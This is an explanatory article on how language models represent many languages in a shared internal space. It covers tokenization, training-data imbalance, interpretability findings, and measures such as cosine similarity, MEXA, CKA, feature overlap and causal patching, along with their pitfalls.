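# How Training-Data Imbalance and Tokenization Shape Shared Multilingual Representations in Language Models

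## How one model represents many languages

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues. Its training data is an enormous collection of writing in many languages, much of it from the web, so a single network with one set of internal numbers can answer a question in French, continue a story in Chinese and translate between the two. Experiments on the inside of these models suggest that they represent much of a text's meaning in a form that their languages share, rather than separately for each language. Researchers call these common representations a shared space. Texts with the same meaning have similar representations in this space, whatever their language. The similarity is strongest in a model's middle layers, and it is closer for some languages than for others.

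### Tokens

A language model receives text as numbers. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens (whole words, fragments of words, punctuation marks) and replaces each with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of openly documented models, developed at Swiss universities, with a vocabulary of 131,072 entries.

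Developers usually build such a vocabulary by byte-pair encoding. They break a sample of text into bytes, the units in which a computer stores characters. An unaccented Latin letter takes up one byte, and a Chinese character usually takes up three. A program finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often, merges it into a new unit, and repeats the process until the vocabulary is full. In English text, "t" and "h" merge almost at once, and "th" and "e" soon afterwards. Any later text is split by applying the same merges in the same order.

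Strings get vocabulary entries because they are frequent in the sample, without any use of a grammar or dictionary. The number of entries is capped, so entries for one language leave fewer for the others. A language that fills most of the sample gets entries for most of its common words. One that hardly appears there gets few, so its words stay in pieces and it needs more tokens per word (the tokenizer's fertility for that language).

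A tokenizer's merge list depends so closely on its training text that *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) presents a method for estimating the mixture of that text from the list alone. Meta's Llama 3, for example, reuses the 100,000 merges of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and adds 27,744 of its own. By this method, the text behind the added merges was an estimated 48.5% non-English, yet Meta reported that only a little more than 5% of the high-quality text used to train Llama 3 itself was non-English. A language's share of a tokenizer's training text can therefore differ greatly from its share of the model's. Developers also reuse tokenizers in later models. Hernández-Cano and colleagues adapted theirs from an earlier model, Mistral-Nemo, after comparing four candidates on 55 languages and finding that the number of tokens it needed varied least between languages. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues,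 2026) describes the next generation, which keeps the same text vocabulary and adds codes for images and sound.

### Vectors, layers and features

The model looks up a vector for each token, which is a list of numbers learned in training. In the smaller Apertus model, which has 8 billion parameters, each vector has 4,096 numbers. At this point "small" and its French equivalent *petit* are two different rows in a table, and nothing in their spelling connects them.

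The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in that model. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, so the vector for "it" can include information about the noun that "it" refers to. The other part, a small network called a multilayer perceptron, processes each position separately. Each part adds its result to the vector it received, so information from an early layer can remain in later ones. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary, selects a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

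Most units, or neurons, in a layer respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features instead. A feature is a direction or unit inside a model that is active when a particular concept or pattern is present. One way to find features is to train a second, much wider network to reproduce what the layers do, while allowing only a few of its units to be active at a time. Researchers then label each of these units by reading the passages that activate it. Some respond to a single word, others to something as general as a sentiment or a step in an argument.

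### The opposite of "small"

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it the same unfinished sentence in English, French and Chinese. The sentence asked for the opposite of "small" (*petit*, 小) and ended with an opening quotation mark, and the model supplied a word for "large" in the language of the prompt. To find out whether it used a separate route for each language or a common one, the team built a replacement for the model's multilayer perceptrons, with 30 million features in all, and traced how those features influenced one another as the model produced its answer.

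The three traces were nearly the same in outline. Features for small size became active early, on the word "small". Features for the relation "antonym" became active in the middle layers at the final position, where the model must produce the next word. Together these led to features that promote words for "large" in many languages. A separate group of features tracked the language of the context, such as a feature for an opening quotation mark in French text, and steered the general "large" to the French or Chinese word. Of the 27 features that the team classed as multilingual, 20 were active in all three prompts. Only 10 had enough influence to appear in the simplified trace of every prompt, so the three routes were similar but not identical.

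A trace of this kind is a hypothesis, because the replacement model only approximates the original. Lindsey and colleagues therefore tested their traces by altering one component of the original model at a time.

The researchers first changed the operation from antonym to synonym. They suppressed the antonym features and inserted synonym features collected from an English prompt asking for a synonym of "small". The model then gave a synonym in the language of each prompt, including French and Chinese, even though the inserted features came only from English. The researchers had to make the inserted features unnaturally strong, using six times their ordinary strength, and the answers began to change at about four times. That threshold was similar in all three languages, as one would expect if they share the same mechanism.

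The team next changed the operand, the concept on which the operation works. At the word "small", they replaced the size features with temperature features from an English prompt about "hot". The model answered with the opposite of "hot", again in the language of the original prompt. Finally, they replaced only the early language-tracking features with those of another language, and the answer changed language but kept its meaning. The clean results of these swaps suggest that meaning and language are separable inside the model.

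English has a privileged position. The shared features for "large" promote the English word more directly than they promote its equivalents in other languages, which depend more on intermediate language-specific features. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the representation is multilingual and that English is its default output.

The interventions are strong evidence that a shared route exists, but this example covers only one simple task in three languages with plenty of text. The team estimates that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. One link in the chain, from "antonym" to "large", runs through attention, which the replacement does not model at all. Determining how common shared routes are requires looking at more text and more models.

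### Three stages

In the French prompt, the tokenizer had split *contraire* ("opposite") into several pieces, and the model had to reassemble them before the multilingual features could become active. It later had to turn the general concept "large" back into French. This suggests that early layers process the words of a particular language, middle layers process meanings, and late layers turn those meanings back into words.

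Lindsey and colleagues tested this on ordinary prose, using paragraphs on many topics and their translations. At each layer, they measured what fraction of the features active in either version were active in both. They used unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. The first and last layers were highly language-specific. The middle layers were much less so, especially in Haiku, which shares more than twice the proportion of features across languages that a smaller model does (Anthropic, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, 2025). An informal follow-up in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) found that the overlap grows with the length of the text. The last sentences of paired English and French paragraphs tended to share more features than the first, so the shared representation seems to need some context to build up.

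The same pattern appears in models of quite different origin. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained small models on five languages, with English making up 20% to 90% of the text, and one model with no English. They scored each feature by how evenly its activity spreads over the languages, from 0 for a feature active in only one language to 1 for a feature equally active in all five. In their twelve-layer models, the average score is low in the early layers, rises in the middle layers and falls again toward the end. A four-layer model did not show this pattern, which suggests that it requires a certain depth, though that model was also trained on simpler text. *LinguaMap* (2026) compares whole vectors instead of features, using prompts in English and five other languages. The similarity between the vectors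 rises sharply in the early layers, holds steady through the middle layers and declines in the last ones.

The three-stage picture is a simplification, partly because the middle layers also carry information about which language the text is in. In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) trained a simple classifier to recognise about 200 languages from the vectors of Llama 3.2 1B. Its accuracy, on a scale where 1 is perfect, stayed between 0.88 and 0.91 in all 16 layers. Parallel sentences in Spanish, Portuguese and French formed three separate clusters, even though their content was the same. These findings are compatible with a shared space, because each vector contains thousands of numbers and can represent both meaning and language. Martins and Dunn accept that language-neutral concepts may exist in the same layers.

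Studies disagree about whether the early layers are language-specific. For Llama 3.1 8B, *CLaS-Bench* (2026) places language-specific information mainly in layers 16 to 32, the second half of the model, and describes the early layers as language-neutral. Harrasse and colleagues do find language-specific features in early layers, but note that these often stand for single tokens. The disagreement may therefore be partly about what qualifies as language-specific. A feature that stands for one French token is specific to French without being a general marker of the language, so a method that searches for general markers will miss it.

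Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, give the most precise timing of the later stages. They chose sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another, copied the vector at the last position of the prompt from the successful run, and wrote it into the failing run at one layer. As a control, they used a vector from a different sentence. In Google's Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, copying from a successful translation into English has almost no effect before layer 15. By layer 16 it switches the output to English, and the vector from the wrong sentence does so just as well, so the vector at that layer carries a language signal without content. Content appears one layer later: in a multiple-choice reading test, accuracy with the right vector rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while accuracy with the wrong one stayed near chance.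 The choice of a particular language other than English settles only around layer 24. Qian and Scherrer found the same order in a Qwen and a Llama model. Their measurements cover only the last position in the prompt, but they agree with the English default that Lindsey and colleagues saw in Haiku using a very different method.

### What the models read

A preference for English is to be expected given the training data. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that 89.70% of the documents used to train Meta's model of that name were in English, 0.17% in German, 0.16% in French and 0.13% in Chinese. There were more than 500 times as many English documents as German ones. Another 8.38% had no identified language, partly because this category included program code. The paper also warns that the model may not suit other languages. A language's percentage of the training mixture is its data share, and a mixture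 in which one language far outweighs the rest shows language imbalance.

Developers rarely publish the language mix of their training data, as *MEXA* (2024) observes, and this is still true. Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, found no detailed statistics in the reports on recent Qwen and Gemma models. To estimate the mixes, they had each model generate 100,000 passages from an empty prompt and identified the language of each passage. For Llama 2, the resulting order of languages was close to the published one, with rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80 for two model sizes. This result supports the estimated order of languages more than the exact percentages.

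Two recent projects do disclose their training mixtures. Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained Apertus on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the mixture in languages other than English. *MrBERT* (2026), which describes a family of models that represent text without generating it, lists token counts by language for its 6.11-trillion-token corpus.

| Model or corpus | English | Largest other language | Basis |
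|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 89.7% | German, 0.17% | published, by documents (*Llama 2*) |
| Llama 3.1 | 92.3% | Chinese, 2.6% | estimate (Takase and Honda) |
| Gemma 3 | 74.9% | Spanish, 6.2% | estimate (Takase and Honda) |
| Qwen 3 | 73.4% | Chinese, 22.8% | estimate (Takase and Honda) |
| MrBERT | 67% | Spanish, 8.6% | published, by tokens (*MrBERT*) |
| Common Crawl (web archive) | 43.0% | Russian, 9.8% | sample (Takase and Honda) |

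Developers therefore increase the imbalance already present on the web. Occitan, a regional language of southern France, has the smallest share on the MrBERT list, with about 0.003% of the tokens. That is still a fair amount of text, 191 million tokens, because the corpus is so large.

A language's share of the training data seems to explain much, but not all, of how closely its representations match those of English. *Language Ranker* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compares Llama 2's published data shares with a measure of cross-lingual alignment, which is how closely the model's internal representation of a sentence matches that of its translation. On this scale, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way, German scores 0.723 against English, and Kannada, with at most 0.01% of the data, scores 0.236. But Chinese, at 0.13%, scores only 0.552, while Swedish, at 0.15%, scores 0.662.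 Welsh scores 0.396 and Urdu 0.275, though neither has more than 0.01%. Swedish and Welsh use the Latin alphabet, as English does, while Chinese and Urdu do not. Swedish is also closely related to English, and a tokenizer built mostly on English will treat all four languages differently. Because all these factors vary across the languages, the scores alone can't show why some languages reach the shared space less cleanly than others.

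## How researchers measure whether languages share representations

The scores for Llama 2, such as 0.723 for German and 0.236 for Kannada, are cosine similarities. The cosine similarity of two vectors x and y depends only on the angle between them:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Here x · y is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖x‖ is the length of x. The result is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

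A model produces one vector for each token, so researchers first have to reduce a sentence to a single vector. Li and colleagues used the last token's vector because these models pass information only from left to right, so only that vector can reflect the whole sentence. They computed the cosine similarity between this vector and that of the English translation in layers 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25, and averaged the five results. They used 2,000 sentence pairs for each language.

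### When all vectors point in similar directions

In many language models, all sentence vectors lie within a fairly narrow cone, a property called anisotropy. This can give sentences with unrelated meanings a high cosine similarity. In a hypothetical model, every sentence vector is the sum of two perpendicular parts, one of length 3 that is the same for all sentences and one of length 1 that depends on meaning. Two unrelated sentences whose meaning-dependent parts are perpendicular to each other still have a cosine similarity of 0.9. A high score can therefore come almost entirely from the shared part. If Welsh vectors have more in common with English vectors, regardless of meaning, than Urdu vectors do, Welsh will score higher than Urdu on similarity to English, even if the model matches sentences in both languages to their English translations equally well.

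*MEXA* tests how much this matters using 116 languages and two models, Gemma 1 7B and Llama 1 7B. For each language, it averages the cosine between English sentences and their translations, and separately between English sentences and unrelated sentences in that language. Across languages, the two averages correlate at 0.92 in Gemma and 0.91 in Llama. Ranking languages by plain cosine therefore largely ranks them by how close their vectors are to English ones overall. The 0.236 for Kannada is hard to interpret for the same reason. Unrelated Kannada and English sentences might score almost as high. If they score close to zero instead, the model is matching translations rather well.

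### MEXA

The MEXA score avoids the problem by asking only whether each sentence is closer to its own translation than to any other sentence. Take n sentences in one language and their n English translations, and write cᵢⱼ for the cosine between sentence i and English sentence j. The true pairs are then the diagonal entries cᵢᵢ. The score is the fraction of true pairs that beat every other entry in their row and in their column:

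MEXA = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ cᵢᵢ > cᵢⱼ and cᵢᵢ > cⱼᵢ for every j ≠ i ]

The bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and as 0 if it does not. Here is an example with three sentences and invented numbers:

| | English 1 | English 2 | English 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sentence 2 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Sentence 3 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

Sentence 1 passes because 0.82 is the largest number in the first row and the first column. Sentence 3 passes with 0.84. Sentence 2 fails because its cosine is 0.81 with its own translation but 0.83 with English sentence 3. MEXA is therefore 2/3. The true pairs have a mean cosine of 0.82, but this is weak evidence of alignment because the six wrong pairs average 0.79. A language can also have a low mean cosine and a perfect MEXA, for example if its true pairs all score 0.40 and its wrong pairs all score 0.10.

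With three sentences, a true pair would win by luck one time in five, since it competes with four other entries. For n sentences the chance is 1/(2n − 1), so longer lists make the test much harder to pass by accident. With 100 sentences, the probability of scoring 0.05 or higher by chance is about 0.00016.

To validate the score, *MEXA* compares it with accuracy on three multiple-choice tasks: Belebele, a reading test, in 116 languages, and machine-translated versions of two English question sets, MMLU and ARC, in 33 and 31 languages. The nine models come from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo families; eight have 7 to 9 billion parameters and one has 70 billion. The score is computed from translations of either 100 sentences in FLORES-200, a set of human-checked translations in about 200 languages, or 103 Bible verses. Across languages, the average correlation between MEXA and task accuracy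 is 0.90 (0.93 with FLORES and 0.88 with the Bible). On Belebele, MEXA also predicts accuracy better than plain cosine similarity, with correlations of 0.93 against 0.77 in Gemma 1 and 0.84 against 0.65 in Llama 1.

The 0.90 correlation comes from the best of several versions of the score, which the project chose using the same correlations. This version represents a sentence by a weighted average of all its token vectors, with more weight on later positions, and averages the scores across all layers. Other combinations give correlations from 0.69 to 0.95, depending on the task and the text. The last-token method, which uses only the final token's vector, does worst on the Bible, probably because models have memorised it. In one large training corpus, exact Bible sentences appear in 92 times as many documents as FLORES sentences, so the vector at the end of a verse may mostly encode the next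 word of a familiar passage.

MEXA measures closeness to English, so predicting a model's accuracy in another language also requires its accuracy in English. *MEXA* multiplies the MEXA score by English accuracy and adjusts for guessing. With four answer options, the ideal prediction is 1/4 + 3/4 × (MEXA × English accuracy). None of the tasks requires writing in the language, and poor machine translation may lower accuracy in the same languages that have little data. A correlation across languages also doesn't establish whether alignment causes the accuracy, which a later section discusses. Finally, the score counts a win by 0.02, as for sentence 1 in the example, the same as a win by 0.50.

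### Centered kernel alignment

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the arrangement of sentences in one language with the arrangement of their translations in another. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues proposed it in 2019 for comparing neural networks, in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Its most common form is linear CKA.

Put the vectors of n English sentences into the rows of a table X, and the vectors of their French translations, in the same order, into the rows of a table Y. Subtract from each column its average, which removes whatever all the sentences of a language have in common. Then compute K = XXᵀ, an n-by-n table with the dot product of every English sentence and every other, and L = YYᵀ, the same table for French. Finally, compare the two tables:

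CKA(X, Y) = ⟨K, L⟩ / √(⟨K, K⟩ ⟨L, L⟩)

Here ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, so CKA is the cosine between two tables of similarities. It runs from 0 to 1 and is high when sentences that are close together in English are also close together in French.

Rotating all the French vectors together does not change L, so it does not change CKA. CKA can therefore compare two models with unrelated coordinate systems, but it also gives the same score to a shared space and to two separate spaces with the same layout. If every French vector were its English counterpart turned by 90 degrees, each translation pair would have a cosine of 0 and CKA would be 1.

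*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) compared small models that had each learned only one language, from separate texts. Across 36 language pairs, last-layer CKA averaged 0.71, although the models had never shared a representation space. Looking up translations by cosine similarity succeeded 0.2% of the time. The researchers then used parallel sentences to find the rotation that best mapped one model's vectors onto the other's. This raised lookup success to 89% but left CKA at 0.71, because rotation doesn't change CKA.

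A raw CKA value also needs a baseline. Zhou and colleagues obtained one by keeping one language's sentences in order and shuffling the other's, so that sentences were no longer paired with their translations. This removes the correspondence in meaning but leaves the sentences and models unchanged. With a weighted average of token vectors, CKA on FLORES was 0.78 for true translations and 0.17 for shuffled pairs. Only the difference, 0.61, is evidence of matching meanings.

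### Criticisms of CKA

The shuffled score is above zero because chance similarities add up when vectors are long and there are few sentences. According to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), standard CKA tends towards 1 as the ratio of vector length to number of samples grows, even for random, unrelated data. The paper recommends a debiased formula, whose values can be negative.

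Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that chance similarity can create a false trend of alignment increasing with model size. If the numbers in each vector vary independently and equally, the chance level of CKA grows roughly as d/n, where d is the length of the vectors and n is the number of samples. Larger models usually have longer vectors, so they can look better aligned for that reason alone. They also usually have more layers. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another, which means 1,024 comparisons for two 32-layer models, and report the best match. The more pairs they compare, the higher the best score they can expect by chance.

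Gröger and colleagues correct for chance by shuffling the pairing of items many times, setting a threshold that chance scores rarely exceed, counting anything below it as zero and rescaling the rest. If a study reports the best pair of layers, it must also pick the best pair in every shuffle. When they applied this correction to earlier evidence that image and language models become more alike as they grow, the trend in CKA largely disappeared, but agreement about nearest neighbours remained. The chance level of that agreement is k/(n − 1) when each item has k neighbours among n items, so it does not depend on vector length. MEXA also relies on nearest neighbours, so it should be less open to this objection than CKA.

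*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) disputes part of this diagnosis. It reduces every model's vectors to 128 dimensions and remeasures how CKA, minus its shuffled average, rises with model size in the BLOOMZ language models. The strength of the trend did not change in the middle layers and fell only from 0.92 to 0.85 in the last layer, so width cannot explain the trend. The paper instead links the chance level to effective dimension, the number of directions in which the vectors actually vary. Both sides subtract or calibrate against a shuffled baseline, so the dispute does not weaken the case for using one.

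Outliers can also distort CKA, and shuffling does not fix this. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) took two identical sets of vectors and moved some of the vectors in one set far away in a single direction. They proved that, as the distance grows, CKA approaches a limit proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the smaller of the fractions moved and left in place. Moving one vector out of 10,000 can therefore bring CKA close to zero, although the other 9,999 still match perfectly. The next layer of a network can easily be insensitive to such a shift. The team also trained networks to have almost any CKA value with little change in the networks' behavior.

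Low CKA values are no more conclusive than high ones. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two networks can compute the same function while their linear CKA is arbitrarily close to zero. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that a popular CKA estimator gives very small values for perfectly aligned representations when researchers record only a few inputs and a few neurons.

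### Counting shared features

Cosine and CKA both treat a vector as a whole. Researchers who have broken the vectors down into features can ask which features two languages have in common. Lindsey and colleagues measured feature overlap as intersection over union, also known as Jaccard similarity. If A is the set of features active in an English paragraph and B the set active in its French translation, then

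overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose the English text activates 120 features, the French text activates 100, and 60 of these are the same. Together the texts activate 160 distinct features, so the overlap is 60/160, or 0.375. The overlap is usually lower, and never higher, than the fraction of one language's features that the other shares. If each text activates 128 features and they have 64 in common, half of each set is shared but the overlap is only 0.33.

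Lindsey and colleagues counted a feature as active if it responded anywhere in a paragraph, however weakly. Longer texts give features more chances to activate by accident, so this alone could have made overlap rise with length. Anthropic checked this in its follow-up by comparing unrelated English and French sentences. Accidental activity should affect first and last sentences alike, but unrelated last sentences overlapped less than unrelated first ones, while translations showed the opposite pattern. The features had become more specific to the content as the text went on.

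The score that Harrasse and colleagues gave each feature for the spread of its activity over languages is its language entropy. They ran 600,000 short sequences of 16 tokens, with equal numbers from each of five languages, through their models. For each feature they counted the sequences in each language in which it was active on at least one token. Dividing each count by the total gives five proportions p₁ to p₅, and the entropy is

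H = −Σ pₗ log pₗ

Dividing H by log 5, its largest possible value, puts the score between 0 and 1. A feature that is equally active in all five languages has a proportion of 0.2 for each and scores 1. If a feature has 96% of its activity in English and 1% in each other language, the English term adds 0.039 to H and the other four terms add a total of 0.184, so H is 0.223 with natural logarithms. Dividing by log 5, which is 1.609, gives a score of about 0.14. A feature whose activity is split equally between only French and German scores 0.43.

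The sample needs equal numbers of sequences from each language. If 90% of it were English and 2.5% came from each other language, a feature with no language preference would score only about 0.29. Harrasse and colleagues also computed the score on just the 100 sequences that activate a feature most strongly and got similar results.

Entropy measures how evenly a feature activates across languages, without comparing translations. A feature that responds to commas will score close to 1 if the languages use commas equally often. A feature that responds to one topic in Arabic and an unrelated one in German will also score close to 1 if it activates equally often in both. Overlap has a similar weakness, which a baseline of unrelated texts only partly corrects. Both measures show whether a feature is active, but not how the model uses it.

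### Causal tests

Two languages can have similar representations that play no part in the model's answer, because the later layers might use other directions in the same vectors. To test whether the model uses what the representations have in common, researchers change something inside the model and see how the output changes. In ablation, they remove a component, for instance by setting a feature to zero. If performance on a task drops in several languages, the component is necessary in all of them. In patching, they replace a component with its value from another run of the model, called the donor. Unlike ablation, patching can test whether a representation formed in one language works in another.

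In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) patch concepts in EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model for mainly European languages. Each prompt gives five example translations, then asks the model to translate a single word. One prompt asks for Spanish *molino* ("mill") in English, and another asks for the Polish word for "mill" in Russian. The researchers record the vectors at the last token of the word being translated, from a chosen layer onward, and average them across prompts. They then ask the model to translate Estonian *seelik* ("skirt") into French, and overwrite the vectors at the same position with the average. If the model answers *moulin*, French for "mill", the inserted vectors have changed the concept but not the output language.

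Neither French nor Estonian contributed to those vectors. If each language had its own code for "mill", averaging the codes would produce a meaningless vector, and the model couldn't use it to produce the French word. The method therefore works only if the donor languages share a representation and the model can express that representation in French. The team tested 256 pairs of concepts and, for each pair of languages in the final prompt, drew on up to 42 other language pairs. In most cases, the patched model gave the intended word about as often as, or more often than, it did when prompted for the word directly.

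When a patched model scores higher than one asked directly to translate, the gain may not reflect better knowledge of the language. Körner and colleagues read the answers to find out where the improvement came from. Asked to translate French *coin* ("corner") into English, the unpatched model copies the word, and for *femme* it answers "woman" where the word list expects "wife". Patching can raise the score by switching the model from copying to translating, or by selecting the expected sense. The team also scored whole words because the usual shortcut, the probability of the first token, cannot distinguish "organ" from "organizer" if both begin with the same token.

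Patching an entire vector is also a coarse method. *Beyond Language* (2026), which patches vectors from English prose into problems in mathematical notation, points out that the intervention replaces every dimension at once. An effect may therefore come from the meaning, from the language, or from some general signal about the task. To separate these, Qian and Scherrer compared four donors: the matching sentence, the wrong sentence, the average over all successful runs, and the average difference between successful and failing runs, which they added to the existing vector. At layer 16 of Gemma 3 4B, where the output switches to English, all four raise the translation score by 28 to 32 points. At layer 17, in pairs where the output language stays the same, the matching sentence raises the score by 1.8 points, which would be weak evidence on its own, but the wrong sentence lowers it by 2.4.

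Their work also shows why feature counts need a causal check. Adding one direction to the vector reproduces the switch to English, but no set of features they tried did. The later distinction between related languages shows up clearly in the features, yet changing those features at the last position of the prompt does not change the output language. The features also never reconstruct the original vector perfectly, so any feature-based test misses whatever they leave out.

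Zhou and colleagues also patched vectors between their separately trained models. They took the vector for a country name from the English model, rotated it and inserted it into another language's model in the middle of a sentence about a different country's capital. This raised the probability of the inserted country's capital in 66% to 85% of cases, depending on the language. Vectors from the receiving model itself did so in 76% to 98% of cases, and random vectors in about half. A higher probability is weaker evidence than a changed answer, but it shows that the receiving model used the foreign vector, which CKA could not show.

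### Similar but not interchangeable

*Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Bogdanov and Huang, 2026) directly compared similarity with interchangeability. Five models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters solved school mathematics problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. The researchers kept only the problems that a model solved correctly in all six languages, which left 60 to 202 per model. At each layer studied, they trained two sparse autoencoders, networks that break the model's internal vectors down into features, with 128 features active at a time. Both learned to reconstruct the vectors, and one also learned to give similar features to solutions of the same problem across languages.

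They then took the features active in two languages and replaced their values in one language with their values in the other, leaving the rest of the vector unchanged. If the features are interchangeable, the model's prediction of the next token should hardly change. They measured the change by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. They subtracted the divergence from same-language swaps, then divided by the average number of features swapped.

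| Model | Active features shared, ordinary autoencoder | Average rise in CKA with the second autoencoder | Layers where swaps became less disruptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11–62% | 0.19 | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13–51% | 0.23 | 14 of 14 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4–6% | 0.57 | 7 of 17 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | 0.24 | 7 of 20 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87–96% | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |

CKA rose in every model, including Gemma, where swaps became more disruptive in every layer. It rose most in Llama, where swapping worked better in fewer than half the layers. Only the autoencoder had changed, not the language models, so a similarity score computed on features partly reflects how researchers obtained those features.

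The Gemma results also show that feature overlap can be misleading, because a feature can be active in two languages without its values being interchangeable between them. With the ordinary autoencoder, about nine in ten of Gemma's active features were shared between languages, more than in any other model. Yet swapping their values between languages changed the most likely next token in 18% to 63% of cases, depending on the layer. These rates aren't fairly comparable with Llama's, since a swap in Llama involves only a handful of features. In one check on Gemma, values from a different problem were slightly less disruptive than values from the same problem in another language, so the shared features apparently had little to do with the particular problem. When Bogdanov and Huang inspected the most consistently shared features across models, they found many that marked the ends of sentences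 or phrases introducing an answer.

Some of the disruption may not be caused by language. Each model wrote its own solution in each language, and the researchers matched positions by counting back from the end, so a swap could combine different steps of the reasoning. They had only one solution per problem in each language, so they could not measure how much disruption a swap between two differently worded solutions in the same language would cause. They also chose the strength of the second autoencoder's extra training goal using a single layer of Qwen3-1.7B and applied it to all five models, which may have favoured the two Qwen models.

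## A language's share and amount of training data

A simple explanation for uneven alignment is that a model aligns a language more closely with English when that language makes up more of the training text. Li and colleagues argued for this in 2024, using Llama 2. They described a strong correlation between a language's data share and its similarity to English, and illustrated it with eight languages, four with shares of 0.13% to 0.17% and four with at most 0.01%. Their appendix gives scores for more languages, and Meta has published the data shares of several of these, so the correlation can be tested more closely.

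| Language | Share of Llama 2's training documents | Similarity to English | Family | Script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.17% | 0.723 | Indo-European | Latin |
| French | 0.16% | 0.737 | Indo-European | Latin |
| Swedish | 0.15% | 0.662 | Indo-European | Latin |
| Spanish | 0.13% | 0.768 | Indo-European | Latin |
| Russian | 0.13% | 0.734 | Indo-European | Cyrillic |
| Chinese | 0.13% | 0.552 | Sino-Tibetan | Chinese |
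| Dutch | 0.12% | 0.709 | Indo-European | Latin |
| Italian | 0.11% | 0.706 | Indo-European | Latin |
| Polish | 0.09% | 0.664 | Indo-European | Latin |
| Malay | at most 0.01% | 0.651 | Austronesian | Latin |
| Welsh | at most 0.01% | 0.396 | Indo-European | Latin |
| Western Frisian | at most 0.01% | 0.378 | Indo-European | Latin |
| Kannada | at most 0.01% | 0.236 | Dravidian | Kannada |

Most languages with almost no data score far below the rest, which supports the claim. But among the nine languages from German to Polish, the rank correlation between share and similarity is only about 0.3. Swedish and Chinese have nearly equal shares, yet their scores differ by 0.11. Spanish, Russian and Chinese have the same published share, but Spanish scores 0.216 higher than Chinese. That is about two thirds of the difference between German and Welsh, whose shares differ at least seventeenfold.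 The nine shares span a narrow range, which leaves little room for a strong correlation, but this can't explain why Chinese scores so far below the others. Chinese is the only one of the nine outside the Indo-European family. Its script alone is unlikely to be the reason, because Russian doesn't use the Latin alphabet either and scores about as high as French.

Dutch and Western Frisian make a fairer comparison because both are closely related to English and to each other, and both use the Latin alphabet. Dutch has at least twelve times as much data and scores 0.709, while Western Frisian scores 0.378. Li and colleagues also found a gap of 0.2 or more between the two languages in Gemma, Mistral and Qwen, so being related to English and sharing its script doesn't make up for having much less training text.

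Malay seems to be an exception. It has almost no text of its own but scores nearly the same as Swedish. It is very similar to Indonesian, which has 0.03% of the documents, and language-identification software easily confuses the two. Malay probably benefits from Indonesian text, so a language's own share can understate how much useful text the model was trained on.

More data may also narrow the gap for a language as distant from English as Chinese. Chinese scores about as high as the European languages in Qwen 7B, which Li and colleagues attribute to additional training on Chinese text.

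Plain cosine similarities like these can mislead, but the scores in *MEXA* show a similar overall pattern. In Llama 1 and Llama 3.1, languages with more text on the web align better with English across the layers. OLMo 1.7, whose training text is more heavily English, has an average MEXA score of 0.04 over 116 languages, compared with 0.40 for Llama 3.1 8B. But the two models differ in many ways besides their language mix.

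### Newer models

Researchers can't easily repeat the Llama 2 comparison on later Llama models. For Llama 3.1, Meta states that about 8% of the training mixture was multilingual and describes software that identifies 176 languages, but it doesn't publish each language's share. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of what developers disclose about training data, gives the model a score of zero for language composition.

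One substitute is a language's share of the web archive Common Crawl. *M-GATE* (2026) compares this share with how well language models translate into 29 languages. Average scores run from 0.89 for Portuguese to 0.29 for Fijian. The correlation between translation score and the logarithm of the share is 0.86, so doubling a language's share from 0.01% to 0.02% should help about as much as doubling it from 1% to 2%. This correlation is strong evidence that share predicts performance, but it leaves about a quarter of the variation unexplained. Maltese, for example, scores about 0.74 with one of the lowest shares. Translation scores also don't measure internal representations.

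EuroLLM is more informative because its developers disclosed approximate shares. Spanish and French each make up around 6% of its training text, Chinese 3% to 4%, Russian and Polish 2% to 3%, and Estonian and Finnish around 1%. Körner and colleagues found that accuracy in translating single words rises with these shares. They also conclude from patching experiments that a language's alignment with the shared space depends on its share of the training data. The model largely fails on Welsh and Swahili, which are absent from that data. Cantonese is absent too, yet the model translates it fairly well, especially to and from Mandarin. As with Malay, text in a closely related language seems to substitute for text in the language itself.

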